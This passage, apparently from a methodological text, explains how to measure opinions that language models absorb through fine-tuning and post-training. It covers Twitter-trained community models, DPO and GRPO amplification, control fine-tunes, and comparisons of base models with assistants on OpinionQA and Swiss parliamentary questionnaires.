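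The fine-tuned models got about one more target right than this search did. The search gave the wrong answer for illegal immigrants and big business, while the models usually gave the wrong answer for White people. These disagreements are too few to establish which method is better. When Jiang and colleagues scored everything with VADER instead, both methods were right 93.3% of the time.

The prompt mattered more than the choice between these methods. The fine-tuned models' accuracy was 84.7% when the prompt was only the target's name, 91.3% with "X is a", 96.0% with "X is" and 97.3% with "X is the". Given only the name, the models often produced fragments, such as the name followed by question marks. Their average accuracy over the four prompts was 92.3%, slightly below that of the best keyword search. The keyword search's accuracy fell to 86.7% when it looked for full names such as "Joe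 Biden" instead of surnames.

A model can agree with a survey without having learned its opinions from the fine-tuning text. GPT-3 Curie, a larger OpenAI model, hadn't seen the collected tweets but got 28 targets right when its prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think", so it must have picked up the parties' preferences in pretraining. Better evidence for the effect of the fine-tuning text comes from the original GPT-2, which never exceeded 77.3% accuracy with the same kind of prompt. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on both parties' tweets together and named the party in the prompt. That model was right at most 53% of the time, so learning to write like Twitter users in general doesn't explain the agreement with the survey.

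The test was also fairly easy, because the parties' average ratings differed by more than 11 points for 25 of the 30 targets, and by 60 points for Donald Trump. The models were wrong about white people, for whom the difference was only 6 points. The result supports using such models to find the direction of a large difference in opinion, but doesn't establish that they can measure its size.

### When the model repeats its training text

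Jiang and colleagues checked how much of the text generated with the best prompt was copied. They found that 65% of the Republican model's texts and 70% of the Democratic model's texts appeared in each model's own training tweets. This may help explain why the models and the keyword search performed so similarly, since both were largely averaging the sentiment of real tweets.

Copying isn't necessarily a problem for an analyst who wants to know what a community wrote, because a member of the community posted the copied tweet. But it makes a large sample look more informative than it is. The phrase "Hispanic people" occurred in only 21 of the Republican tweets, yet the Republican model generated 1,000 texts about Hispanic people. The model may also have learned from tweets with other wording, such as "Hispanics", but a standard error that treats the 1,000 texts as separate opinions would still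 be far too small.

A model that copies its training text may also not have learned an attitude that extends beyond the sentences it was trained on. To check, an analyst can search the generated texts for long runs of words from the training text, then calculate the scores with and without the texts that match. If a gap between groups exists only among the copies, the model is repeating posts about the groups and hasn't shown a wider attitude towards them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that researchers who want less repetition use fewer passes through the data.

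### Deleting opinions from the training text

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on the same collection of partisan tweets, with only one pass through the data, and again had them complete "We are" and "They are". One sentence from a model fine-tuned on Republican tweets began "They are the evil Democrats". Before fine-tuning, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.86 times as high after "We are" as after "They are". Afterwards they were 4.61 times as high. The odds of a negative sentence were 1.82 times as high after "They are" as after "We are" before fine-tuning, and 6.50 times as high afterwards.

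Positive sentences also became rarer after both openings, but the drop was smaller after "We are", which widened the difference between them. A reader who saw only the larger odds ratio might wrongly conclude that the models had become more positive about "us".

To test whether the tweets' opinions caused the change, Hu and colleagues edited the training text. They looked for sentences containing words for "we" or "they" and used VADER to find those positive about "we" or negative about "they". They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the complete data and on six versions that lacked half or all of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both.

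Removing half of either type reduced the biases only slightly. Removing all of one type reduced them further, and removing all of both lowered them to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below. The preference for "we" almost disappeared. Hu and colleagues selected the sentences with VADER but measured the outcome with a different classifier, so the reduction was not only an artifact of VADER's scoring.

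This is much stronger evidence than a comparison before and after fine-tuning, because the researchers changed the opinions and kept most of the other text. But the most heavily edited version still contained negative sentences about "us" and positive ones about "them", with nothing to balance them. Training on it could have pushed the model away from GPT-2's original bias, so we can't tell from the final score how much of that bias would remain after training on text without any opinions about "us" and "them".

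### Mixing opinions in known proportions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions more precisely by selecting questions from OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions, where two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This gave them 200 questions for Democrats versus Republicans, 156 for college graduates versus people with at most a high school education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants versus everyone else.

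Liu and colleagues rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each and trained models on these versions. The original forms of those questions are the covered questions. The other half, which the models never trained on, are the uncovered questions. For each pair of groups, they made eleven training sets, in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

They trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using combinations of three methods:

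- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given answer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers, eight in this study, and reinforces those that earn a higher reward than the rest.

Every model began with SFT. Some had no further training, some went on to DPO or GRPO, and some had both, in either order, for a total of five training paths. In the main experiment, any earlier stages used an equal mix of the two groups' answers, and only the mix in the last stage varied.

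#### Agreement and amplification

Let *p* be the share of the training examples with the first group's answer. After training, *n*₁(*p*) is the number of questions on which the model chooses the first group's most common answer, and *n*₂(*p*) is the number on which it chooses the second group's. The agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1(p)}{n_1(p)+n_2(p)}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with the two groups equally often. The amplification score measures how far the model goes beyond the imbalance in its training set:

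$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p, & p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p), & p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

For example, one Llama model had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that were 60% Democratic. Of the covered questions that it answered like either party, it gave the Democratic answer to 72%. Its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues report amplification for each model and pair of groups, averaged over the eight unequal mixtures between 10% and 90%. Averaging those results again gives one figure per training path:

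| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

A model that always sided with the majority in its training set would average 25 points, the highest possible average. On covered questions, the scores were positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training path. Amplification also persisted after SFT when Liu and colleagues added up to five times as many general knowledge questions to the training set. It mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

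On questions the training text did not cover, the models' answers still moved towards the majority in the training set, but less strongly. The scores changed most as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and levelled off outside that range. On a subject that a forum rarely discusses, a model may therefore give similar answers whether 70% or 100% of the forum's opinions lean one way.

#### How much of the amplification comes from the scoring

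Liu and colleagues recorded only a model's most probable answer to each question, which can create amplification by itself. A model trained on a 70–30 split might give the first group's answer a probability of 0.7 on every question, matching the training set exactly. That answer would still be recorded every time, so the model's agreement score would be 1.

They repeated the analysis with a score that compares the model's full distribution of answers with each group's. Amplification fell for every path, most for SFT, but remained positive. However, this score can also exaggerate, because the two groups often gave similar answers. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes to a question, a model that says yes with probability 0.7 gets the maximum Democratic score.

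The scoring could therefore account for some or all of the amplification after SFT. This is less likely for the two paths that end with DPO, because DPO made the models confident in their answers, and a confident model's samples nearly always match its top answer. Averaging many answers sampled at a temperature of 1 would show whether it does, since a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.7 would then score about 0.7.

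When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too. A model trained on mostly Democratic answers, for instance, then tended to choose Republican ones. The models seem to have learned which option numbers to choose more than which opinions to favor. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how training methods handle conflicting examples than of how opinions spread in ordinary text.

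### Why the starting model matters

Simple subtraction assumes that the same text adds the same amount to a score, wherever the score started. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving Llama models a strong preference with SFT and then training them again on various mixtures. These are the results on covered questions when 60% of the answers in the second stage were Democratic:

| Share of agreement with Democrats before the second stage | After more SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
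|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Democratic | Republican | Republican |
| 0.51 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
| 0.98 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |

A model counts as Democratic if its agreement score is above 0.6 and Republican if it is below 0.4. Further SFT largely replaced a model's old preference with one that matched the new mixture of answers. With DPO, the model that had started out entirely Republican still leaned Republican until 70% of the new answers were Democratic, which made it neutral. At 80%, it leaned Democratic.

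The mathematics of DPO explains why. Consider one question with two answers, *a* and *b*, where *a* is the preferred answer in a share *p* of the training pairs. Write π₀ for the model's probabilities before DPO and π for those after it. The DPO loss is lowest when

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. With equal numbers of pairs on each side, *p* is 0.5, the last term is zero, and the model keeps its original preference. This matches what Liu and colleagues observed. SFT's loss has no term for the starting model and is lowest when π(*a*) = *p*, whatever the model preferred before.

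The same formula helps explain the strong amplification under DPO. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so if 70% of the pairs favor *a*, the last term is 10 × log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 8.5, which multiplies the odds of *a* by nearly 5,000. Training usually stops before the odds shift that much, but even a modest majority pushes the model towards giving *a* almost every time.

GRPO also depends on the starting model because it can reinforce only answers that the model writes. If all eight sampled answers are Republican, they get nearly the same reward and the model has little to learn from. The model that started out entirely Republican still leaned Republican after GRPO training that rewarded only Democratic answers.

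Subtraction gives misleading results in these cases. DPO on text with 60% Democratic answers raised the neutral model's agreement score from 0.51 to 0.75, a shift of 0.24. The model that started at 0.98 could rise by at most 0.02. An analyst comparing the two shifts could conclude that the second model's training text contained hardly any Democratic opinions, although both models were trained on the same text.

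Most community models, including Wald and Pfahler's, are made by further training a model to predict text, which is closer to SFT than to DPO. The bigger risk for these models is that fine-tuning erases part of the baseline model's bias, as described earlier. With DPO, the baseline preference carries over in the log-odds, but not in the scores that analysts usually subtract.

### Political shifts from text without politics

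A shift can also appear when the fine-tuning text has nothing to do with the opinions under study. In the study of the Political Compass Test described earlier, Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four assistants on eight datasets. The datasets formed four pairs, each with a political member and a control that was meant to be neutral:

| Task | Control text | Political text |
|---|---|---|
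| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled left, right or center |
| Conversation | General conversations | Voters' conversations with language models about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political questions and answers |
| Summarizing | Scientific papers | Political news |

Four assistants, four tasks, and two scores (economic and social) gave 32 comparisons with the original assistants for each kind of text. Fine-tuning on the political text changed the score significantly in 24 of them, and fine-tuning on the control text did so in 26. Mathematics problems moved Llama 3's economic score by 3.2 points on a scale from −10 to +10, while political questions and answers moved it by 0.4.

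Kamal and colleagues go too far in concluding that the political content of the data made no difference. The two kinds of text caused significant shifts about equally often, but the shifts often differed. General and political conversations moved Llama 3's social score in opposite directions, and 13 of the 15 comparisons they list between the social scores of the two kinds of fine-tuned model were significant.

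The significance tests also overstate the certainty of these results. Kamal and colleagues tested each model up to 80 times, but most of the decoding settings barely mattered, so the 80 results contain little more information than one result for each of the ten prompt wordings would. The study does establish that a shift from the original model isn't enough to show that a model learned political opinions from political text.

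*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found something similar with two copies of an assistant fine-tuned to have opposite preferences about sports teams. The original assistant gave one answer a probability above 95% on eight of nine political questions. Both copies spread their probabilities over more answers, and their distributions were similar. Someone who had trained only one copy might have attributed the change to the politics of that team's fans.

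### Building a control fine-tune

A control fine-tune is a copy of the baseline model fine-tuned in the same way as the main model, but on text without the opinions under study. Both models undergo the same general changes, so comparing them isolates the effect of the opinions better than comparing the main model with the baseline does.

In the earlier equation for a fine-tuned model's score, *r* is the fraction of the baseline score that survives, *t* is the change in tone, and *o*(*g*) is the effect of what the text says about the target. The control fine-tune *C* lacks the last part:

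$$\bar{s}_C(g) = r\,\bar{s}_0(g) + t$$

Subtracting the control's group gap from the main model's gap gives

$$G_F(A,B) - G_C(A,B) = o(A) - o(B)$$

The baseline gap no longer appears, so the analyst doesn't need to know *r*. GPT-Neo's gap between Christians and Muslims was 0.130, and the gap in Wald and Pfahler's model of a Muslim forum was 0.031, a reduction of 0.099. If a control fine-tuned on similar posts without opinions about religion also had a gap of about 0.03, the forum's opinions would have contributed almost nothing to the reduction. If the control's gap were still 0.130, the forum's opinions would account for the whole reduction.

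This works only if *r* and *t* are about the same in both models. The control therefore needs the same starting model, training method, settings, number of tokens, number of passes, and markers (if any) separating posts from replies. Choosing the control's text is harder than matching these.

| Control text | What it matches | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from the same forum that don't mention the targets | Slang, tone and length | Discussions of the targets may have a different tone from the rest |
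| The same posts, with the two groups' names exchanged in a random half | Topics and how often each group appears | Some sentences become nonsense, and words like "church" still identify a group |
| An equal mix of opinions for and against each target | Topics and format | Someone has to label the opinions |
| Unrelated text, such as film reviews | The amount of training | Style and topics differ |

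If the groups are easy to substitute for each other, swapping their names in the forum's posts usually produces the control text closest to the original. Removing the posts about the targets is simpler, but the analyst should replace them with other posts from the forum to keep the amount of text the same. If both controls give similar results, the choice of control text probably isn't causing the difference.

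An equal mix is particularly useful when the base model can't do the task. Liu and colleagues couldn't use their base models as baselines because the models chose the first option on at least 95% of the questions. After SFT on an equal mix, the models could answer in the right format, and their agreement scores were usually close to 0.5. When a base model's scores are meaningless, an analyst could subtract the equal-mix model's scores instead.

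Fine-tuning on text that looks neutral can still change the opinions a model expresses. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), models fine-tuned on left-leaning text about music changed their answers on gun policy, family and economic inequality, much as models fine-tuned on left-leaning text about the economy did. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer sets of 5,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge or the meaning of sentences, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the preferences. On covered questions, their agreement differed by an average of 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points, compared with 63 points between their teachers. These differences are small, but it is safer not to use another language model to write the control text.

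Both models also need several training runs. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with three random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples. The agreement scores had a typical standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the model and training path. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and each kind of model has *R* runs, the standard error from this source is

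$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_C^2}{R}}$$

If scores vary between fine-tuning runs with a standard deviation of 0.04 for both fine-tuning texts, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is 0.057 with one run each and 0.033 with three runs each. Generating more output from a single run doesn't reduce this error.

A control fine-tune can show that the opinions in the text changed the model, but the model may still have learned them inaccurately. Scoring the original posts about each target as well helps to check this. If the posts are warmer towards Christians than Muslims but the model moves the other way relative to its control, the analyst shouldn't present its answers as the forum's view.

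### Whose opinions the text contains

Even a model that reproduces its fine-tuning text perfectly can misrepresent a community if the people who wrote the posts differ from its other members. This problem is easy to overlook in *OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), a website where users could put one question to models of different groups and compare the answers. The models were eleven versions of Llama 2, including German, American, liberal, conservative, male, female and teenage ones. Their training text came from 13 Reddit forums with names like "AskAGerman", where anyone can ask a question but only members of the group are supposed to answer.

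Haller and colleagues trained on the most popular answers, which reflect the people who post and vote on Reddit. Those people may not be typical of Germans or women. The researchers acknowledge that the posters probably don't represent the full groups, and that the groups overlap. When asked about gun laws, the "women" version of the model replied as an Australian.

Some of Haller and colleagues' results are also hard to interpret without a control. On BOLD prompts, the liberal version had the highest share of texts with negative regard for men and for Black, Asian and European Americans. For Black Americans, the share was 16.9%, compared with 15.0% for the conservative version and 10.0% for the American one. This could reflect what liberals on Reddit write, but it could also come from the argumentative style of a political forum, since the conservative version was also among the most negative.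 They don't list scores for the original Llama 2 or for a control fine-tune, which might separate these explanations.

The liberal version was also unusually negative about liberalism, with 26.1% of its texts on the subject showing negative sentiment. The reported shares for liberalism are all multiples of 1/92, which suggests each came from only 92 texts. If so, the standard error of the 26.1% figure is about 4.6 points, and the difference from the conservative version's 16.3% could easily be due to chance.

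Jiang and colleagues had a clearer rule for who belonged to each community, but it covered only about a quarter of the million active users they started with. The rest followed politicians from both parties, or too few politicians to be classified. Frequent posters also had more influence. The collected tweets averaged 41 per Democrat and 66 per Republican, but a few people may have written hundreds.

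Such a sample can mislead. For example, both models rated Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination, among the most popular of the 16 public figures, but in the survey Democrats ranked him eleventh and Republicans eighth. The models' ratings did reflect the tweets, because the keyword search also ranked him first among Democrats and third among Republicans. Yang was more popular with the people who tweeted about him than with the parties' supporters in general.

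A baseline or control fine-tune can't correct for text that doesn't represent the group being studied. Limiting the number of posts per author keeps a few prolific members from dominating the results, but it can't add the opinions of people who never post. Unless a survey supports a broader claim, the analyst should attribute the opinions to the people who wrote the text, such as Twitter users who followed only Democratic politicians, rather than to Democrats in general.

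## Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it

An assistant such as ChatGPT is a fine-tuned model, so the obvious baseline for its opinions is the base model its developer started from. Subtracting that baseline is harder here than for a model fine-tuned on a forum's posts, because post-training changes how a model responds to a prompt. Given the question "Should recreational cannabis be legal?", a base model may write five more survey questions, a forum argument or the start of a news story. An assistant usually responds to the question, often by listing arguments on both sides or declining to choose. If the assistant's texts show less support for legalization than the base model's, the opinion it expresses may have changed, or it may only be responding in a different way.

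### Replies that can't be compared

Weeber and colleagues compared five pairs of base models and assistants, asking every model to reply with a number on a rating scale. The base models gave far more unusable replies, often because they ignored the format or listed several ratings. A few of the assistants' unusable replies were refusals, for example to make a hiring decision. Deleting unusable replies therefore removes different kinds of text from base models and assistants.

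Even a usable reply may be unrelated to the question. The base models in Liu and colleagues' study nearly always chose the first option, so they would pass any check that required only a valid option number.

A base model can look fair on a bias test because it is guessing. Weeber and colleagues used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories that mention two people. In one version, the story doesn't contain the answer, and the bias score measures how far a model's wrong answers lean towards the stereotype. A model that guesses at random between the two people scores about zero. Post-training raised the score from 2.3 to 8.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.2 to 11.9 in Mistral 7B, but lowered it from 12.0 to 4.3 in Qwen3 8B. Weeber and colleagues write that base models were more biased than assistants, which is true of the two Qwen pairs but not of these Llama and Mistral models.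 The low scores of the Llama and Mistral base models may reflect confusion about the task.

Base and chat models also react differently to the same change in a prompt. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen et al., 2023) reworded survey questions in ways known to influence people, such as starting with "Wouldn't you agree", and also added typing errors, which people mostly ignore. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to leading wording but more to typing errors. In 23 of the 29 cases where the errors significantly affected both versions, the effect was larger in the chat version. A gap measured with one wording could therefore grow or shrink after post-training because of the wording alone.

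### OpinionQA and the US public

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made the best-known early comparison in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls and tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they took a model's probabilities for the answer letters, excluding "Refused", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They compared this distribution with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

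Their measure uses the Wasserstein distance described earlier, here counted in steps along the answer scale. For a model *m*, a group *G* and a set of questions *Q*, the closeness is

$$A(m,G) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[1 - \frac{W_1\big(D_m(q),\,D_G(q)\big)}{N_q-1}\right]$$

where *D* is a distribution of answers and *N* is the number of options. A value of 1 means that the model's answers are distributed exactly like the group's. These are some of the results:

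| Closeness to | j1-grande | j1-grande-v2-beta | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.721 |

Santurkar and colleagues classify j1-grande and davinci as base models and the other three as trained with human feedback. They report that the base models were closest to moderate, lower-income and Protestant or Catholic respondents, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy ones. Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), reports that models fine-tuned with human feedback represented the public's opinions less well.

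text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it was further from both groups than davinci was. Its closeness to liberals was 0.053 lower than davinci's, and its closeness to conservatives was 0.090 lower. The two models also aren't a matched pair, since OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a later line of models. AI21's two models are a better match, though Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may already have had some instruction training. In that pair, closeness to conservatives fell by 0.020 and closeness to liberals barely changed.

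Part of the drop comes from the model's confidence. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 looks more representative, with a closeness of 0.9, than a model that gives yes a probability of 1, which has a closeness of only 0.6. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, so it would have lost closeness to most groups even where its answer matched the majority's.

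The base models' answers may have been little more than guesses. Before rescaling, the answer letters received on average as little as about 30% of the probability, depending on the model. The base models also gave "Refused" between 13% and 21% of the rescaled probability, compared with 2% for text-davinci-003 and 1.5% among the people surveyed. A model that spread its probability evenly over five options whatever the question would give "Refused" 20%, so the base models' higher figures aren't evidence of reticence.

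Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this suspicion on 43 models with 25 questions from a US census survey. They presented the options in many different orders and averaged the results to remove any preference for the letter A or the first position. The base models' answers were then almost evenly spread over the options, whatever the question. The assistants' answers varied more from question to question, but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. Even for GPT-4, the most human-like of the models, only 6 of the 25 answers were closer to the census than to an even spread.

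In the Pew polls, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the groups with the most evenly spread answers were lower-income people (by income), moderates (by ideology), and Protestants and Catholics (by religion). A base model that guesses will therefore look closest to these groups, which are the ones Santurkar and colleagues named. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when they reordered the options, but reordering doesn't help if only guesswork remains once the effect of order is removed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal and wealthy groups could also be an artifact. This is less certain, because the assistants' answers did depend on the questions. But a shift measured from a baseline of guesses can't show that post-training replaced one set of opinions with another.

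### Questionnaire Modeling

A base model needs some sign of what kind of document it is continuing. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) provide one by showing the model a questionnaire that someone has nearly finished answering, a method they call Questionnaire Modeling.

The parliamentarians' answers come from Smartvote, a Swiss website that helps voters find candidates with similar views. Of the 200 people elected to the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament in 2023, 192 had filled in its questionnaire. Each prompt contains 60 political questions, such as whether to raise the retirement age, with one parliamentarian's yes or no answer to each. It ends with one of seven statements about values, and the model has to predict that parliamentarian's answer to it. The model does this for every parliamentarian except those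 who gave a neutral answer to the final statement.

For parliamentarian *i*, they take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and rescale them:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{p_i(\text{yes})}{p_i(\text{yes})+p_i(\text{no})}$$

The bias is the average of these predictions minus the share of parliamentarians who really agreed, with $a_i$ equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i$$

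A positive bias means that the model overestimates agreement. These are the results in percentage points for two sizes of Llama 3.1, with the change after post-training worked out from the published scores:

| Statement | 8B base | 8B assistant | Change | 70B base | 70B assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The innocent needn't fear state security measures | 12.3 | 31.5 | +19.2 | 8.2 | 0.0 | −8.2 |
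| Everyone benefits from a free market in the long term | 6.9 | −6.9 | −13.8 | 0.6 | 4.2 | +3.6 |
| The state should redistribute income and wealth | 9.5 | 3.7 | −5.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 | +1.5 |
| A parent at home full-time is best for a child | 17.7 | −28.9 | −46.6 | 21.0 | −26.5 | −47.5 |
| Digitalization offers more opportunities than risks | −26.8 | −73.1 | −46.3 | −23.5 | 0.9 | +24.4 |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | −3.6 | −26.4 | −22.8 | −2.9 | −18.8 | −15.9 |
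| Stronger environmental protection, even at a cost to growth | 13.1 | 30.6 | +17.5 | 4.5 | 10.8 | +6.3 |

Haller and colleagues describe the effect of post-training as moderate or small on most questions. That description fits the 70B model better than the 8B model, for which six of the seven scores moved by more than 13 points. On digitalization, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions.

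The parenting statement shows how to read these scores. Among the parliamentarians, 29.9% agreed with it. The 70B base model's bias of +21.0 means that its average probability of yes was 50.9%. It was split almost evenly on stay-at-home parenting, and it scored as biased because most parliamentarians disagreed with the statement. Post-training lowered the average probability of yes to 3.4%, a bias of −26.5. The assistant's top answer was right for 70.1% of the parliamentarians, the same accuracy as answering no for everyone.

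The 70B base model usually gave yes a probability near 50%. The average over all statements and parliamentarians was 55.2%, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 41.0 for the assistant. A model like this can have a small bias and still predict poorly. On state security, the base model's bias was only 8.2 points, but its top answer was right for 26.5% of the parliamentarians, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

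The third pair, OLMo 7B, shows how bias scores can mislead. The base model answered no in all 1,222 predictions, and the assistant in 1,156 of them. For a model that always answers no, the bias formula returns the Swiss parliamentarians' agreement with a minus sign, such as −29.9 for parenting and −88.9 for digitalization, so the scores would describe only the politicians. The published OLMo scores don't fit the formula either, since the base model's score for digitalization is −94.5, lower than the formula allows. The counts of yes and no are more reliable, and they suggest that OLMo wasn't doing the task. With fewer example questions, the base model no longer always answered no.

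### What the example answers fix and what they add

The most basic problem was that, without the examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the base models' ten most probable next tokens, so there was nothing to compare. Adding the examples means both versions of Llama get an identical prompt and answer in the same form.

The examples also make the assistants less sensitive to wording. Haller and colleagues paraphrased each statement 50 times and measured how much the bias varied. The standard deviation fell from 23.3 to 16.2 points for the 8B assistant and from 25.7 to 14.5 for the 70B assistant. Most of the drop comes from including answered questions, whatever the answers are. With random answers in place of the parliamentarians', the standard deviations were 16.5 and 17.4. The base models varied by less than 5 points, but a model that stays near 50% has little room to vary.

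The tradeoff is that bias is measured relative to the surveyed population. If 70% of the parliamentarians had agreed with the parenting statement, the base model's 50.9% would have been a bias of −19.1 percentage points. The change after post-training would stay the same, because the same human average is subtracted from both models' scores.

Comparing the two models doesn't cancel out the influence of the examples. Both models' predictions depend on the 60 earlier answers, and an assistant may use those answers differently from a base model. Random answers changed many bias scores and reversed the sign of the 70B base model's score on the environment. The last example before the statement had a particularly strong effect.

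The method also measures how a model predicts other people's answers, which may differ from what it writes when a user asks for its view. Llama 3.1 405B, tested only as an assistant, predicted 88.8% of the answers correctly, and five of its seven bias scores were within one standard error of zero. The model could still give every ordinary user the same one-sided answer. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't rule out bias when the model isn't given the examples.

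The shared prompt also isn't equally familiar to both models. A base model may not recognize the markers that separate a user's messages from an assistant's replies. GPT-Neo had a similar problem with the marker Wald and Pfahler used between posts and comments.

### A procedure for the comparison

Before measuring opinions, the analyst can check that both models can do the task by asking questions with obvious answers, half of them yes and half no. The analyst should also present the opinion questions with the options in different orders and include a negated form of each statement. OLMo's base model would fail the negation check because it would reject both a statement and its opposite. If a model fails, its scores in that format shouldn't serve as a baseline.

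**Count what can't be scored.** Refusals, neutral answers and texts that ignore the question need separate columns for each model. Here is an invented example with 100 texts from each:

| Model | Supports | Opposes | Neutral or refuses | Ignores the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36 | 24 | 5 | 35 |
| Assistant | 30 | 5 | 60 | 5 |

From the base model to the assistant, support rises from 60% to 86% among the texts that take a side, but falls from 36% to 30% among all the texts. The two figures move in opposite directions because, as the table shows, the assistant rarely opposes the policy but usually stays neutral.

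Real models show the same problem. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) asked models five differently worded questions about whether they supported politicians' posts on X. Post-training raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen2.5 14B. When all answers were counted, Gemma's consistency across the five questions fell from 60.8% to 49.5%. When neutral and "not sure" answers were excluded, it hardly changed, going from 67.8% to 68.2%. For Qwen, consistency fell slightly when all answers were counted but rose by 7 points when those answers were excluded. Post-training had mostly made the models more neutral, but the figure for all answers would, on its own, have made Gemma look more contradictory.

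**The comparison should use both a shared format and each model's natural one.** The shared format can begin with a few answered questions on unrelated subjects, with equal numbers of yes and no answers in random order. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers a simpler design for multiple-choice questions. The base model gets plain text that ends with "The answer is (", and the assistant gets the same wording inside its usual chat markers, so the prompts differ only in the markers.

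A base model naturally continues a document, while an assistant replies to a user. For the cannabis question, the base model could continue the openings of several newspaper columns and forum posts, and the assistant could answer requests for advice or a short essay. A sentence opening such as "We are", which Hu and colleagues also gave to some instruction-tuned models, is a natural prompt only for the base model. The analyst then uses the same scorer to rate the stance of all the texts and checks the scorer's errors on each model's style.

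**A change should count as a change of opinion only if it appears in both comparisons, in the same direction.** Weeber and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B show why one format isn't enough. When the models judged how likely a landlord would be to invite an applicant to a viewing, the base model rated trans women the same as men who aren't trans, while the assistant rated them 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale. On BBQ's questions about gender identity, the score moved towards the stereotypes, from 3.5 to 8.5. The two tasks don't measure quite the same attitude, but neither result alone would justify a claim that post-training made the model more or less favourable to trans people.

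In the shared format, Llama 70B's answers on parenting shift far towards "no", which meets half of the condition. An analyst would still need to find a similar shift in ordinary text, such as columns written by the base model and advice given by the assistant.

This rule will miss some real changes. Post-training may give the assistant character a firm view that disappears when the prompt asks the model to predict a politician's answers. An auditor should still report that view as a feature of the assistant's replies, since users will encounter it.

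### When there is no base model to compare

Some developers release only the assistant. Weeber and colleagues could test Qwen3 32B only in its post-trained form because its developer had published no base version. Even a published base model can be hard to access. Haller and colleagues found no online service that offered the base version of Llama 3.1 405B.

When a base model is unavailable, a smaller base model and its assistant from the same family are a poor substitute for the missing comparison. On digitalization, for example, post-training produced a fall of 46 points in Meta's 8B model but a rise of 24 in the 70B model. Removing the chat markers from an assistant's prompt doesn't recover the base model either, because post-training has changed the weights.

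An analyst can still compare the assistant with an earlier release or with a human survey, provided the report names that baseline. This shows how the two releases differ, or how far the assistant is from the people surveyed, but does not estimate what post-training changed. Research on post-training in general is better done on a model whose developer publishes the intermediate versions.

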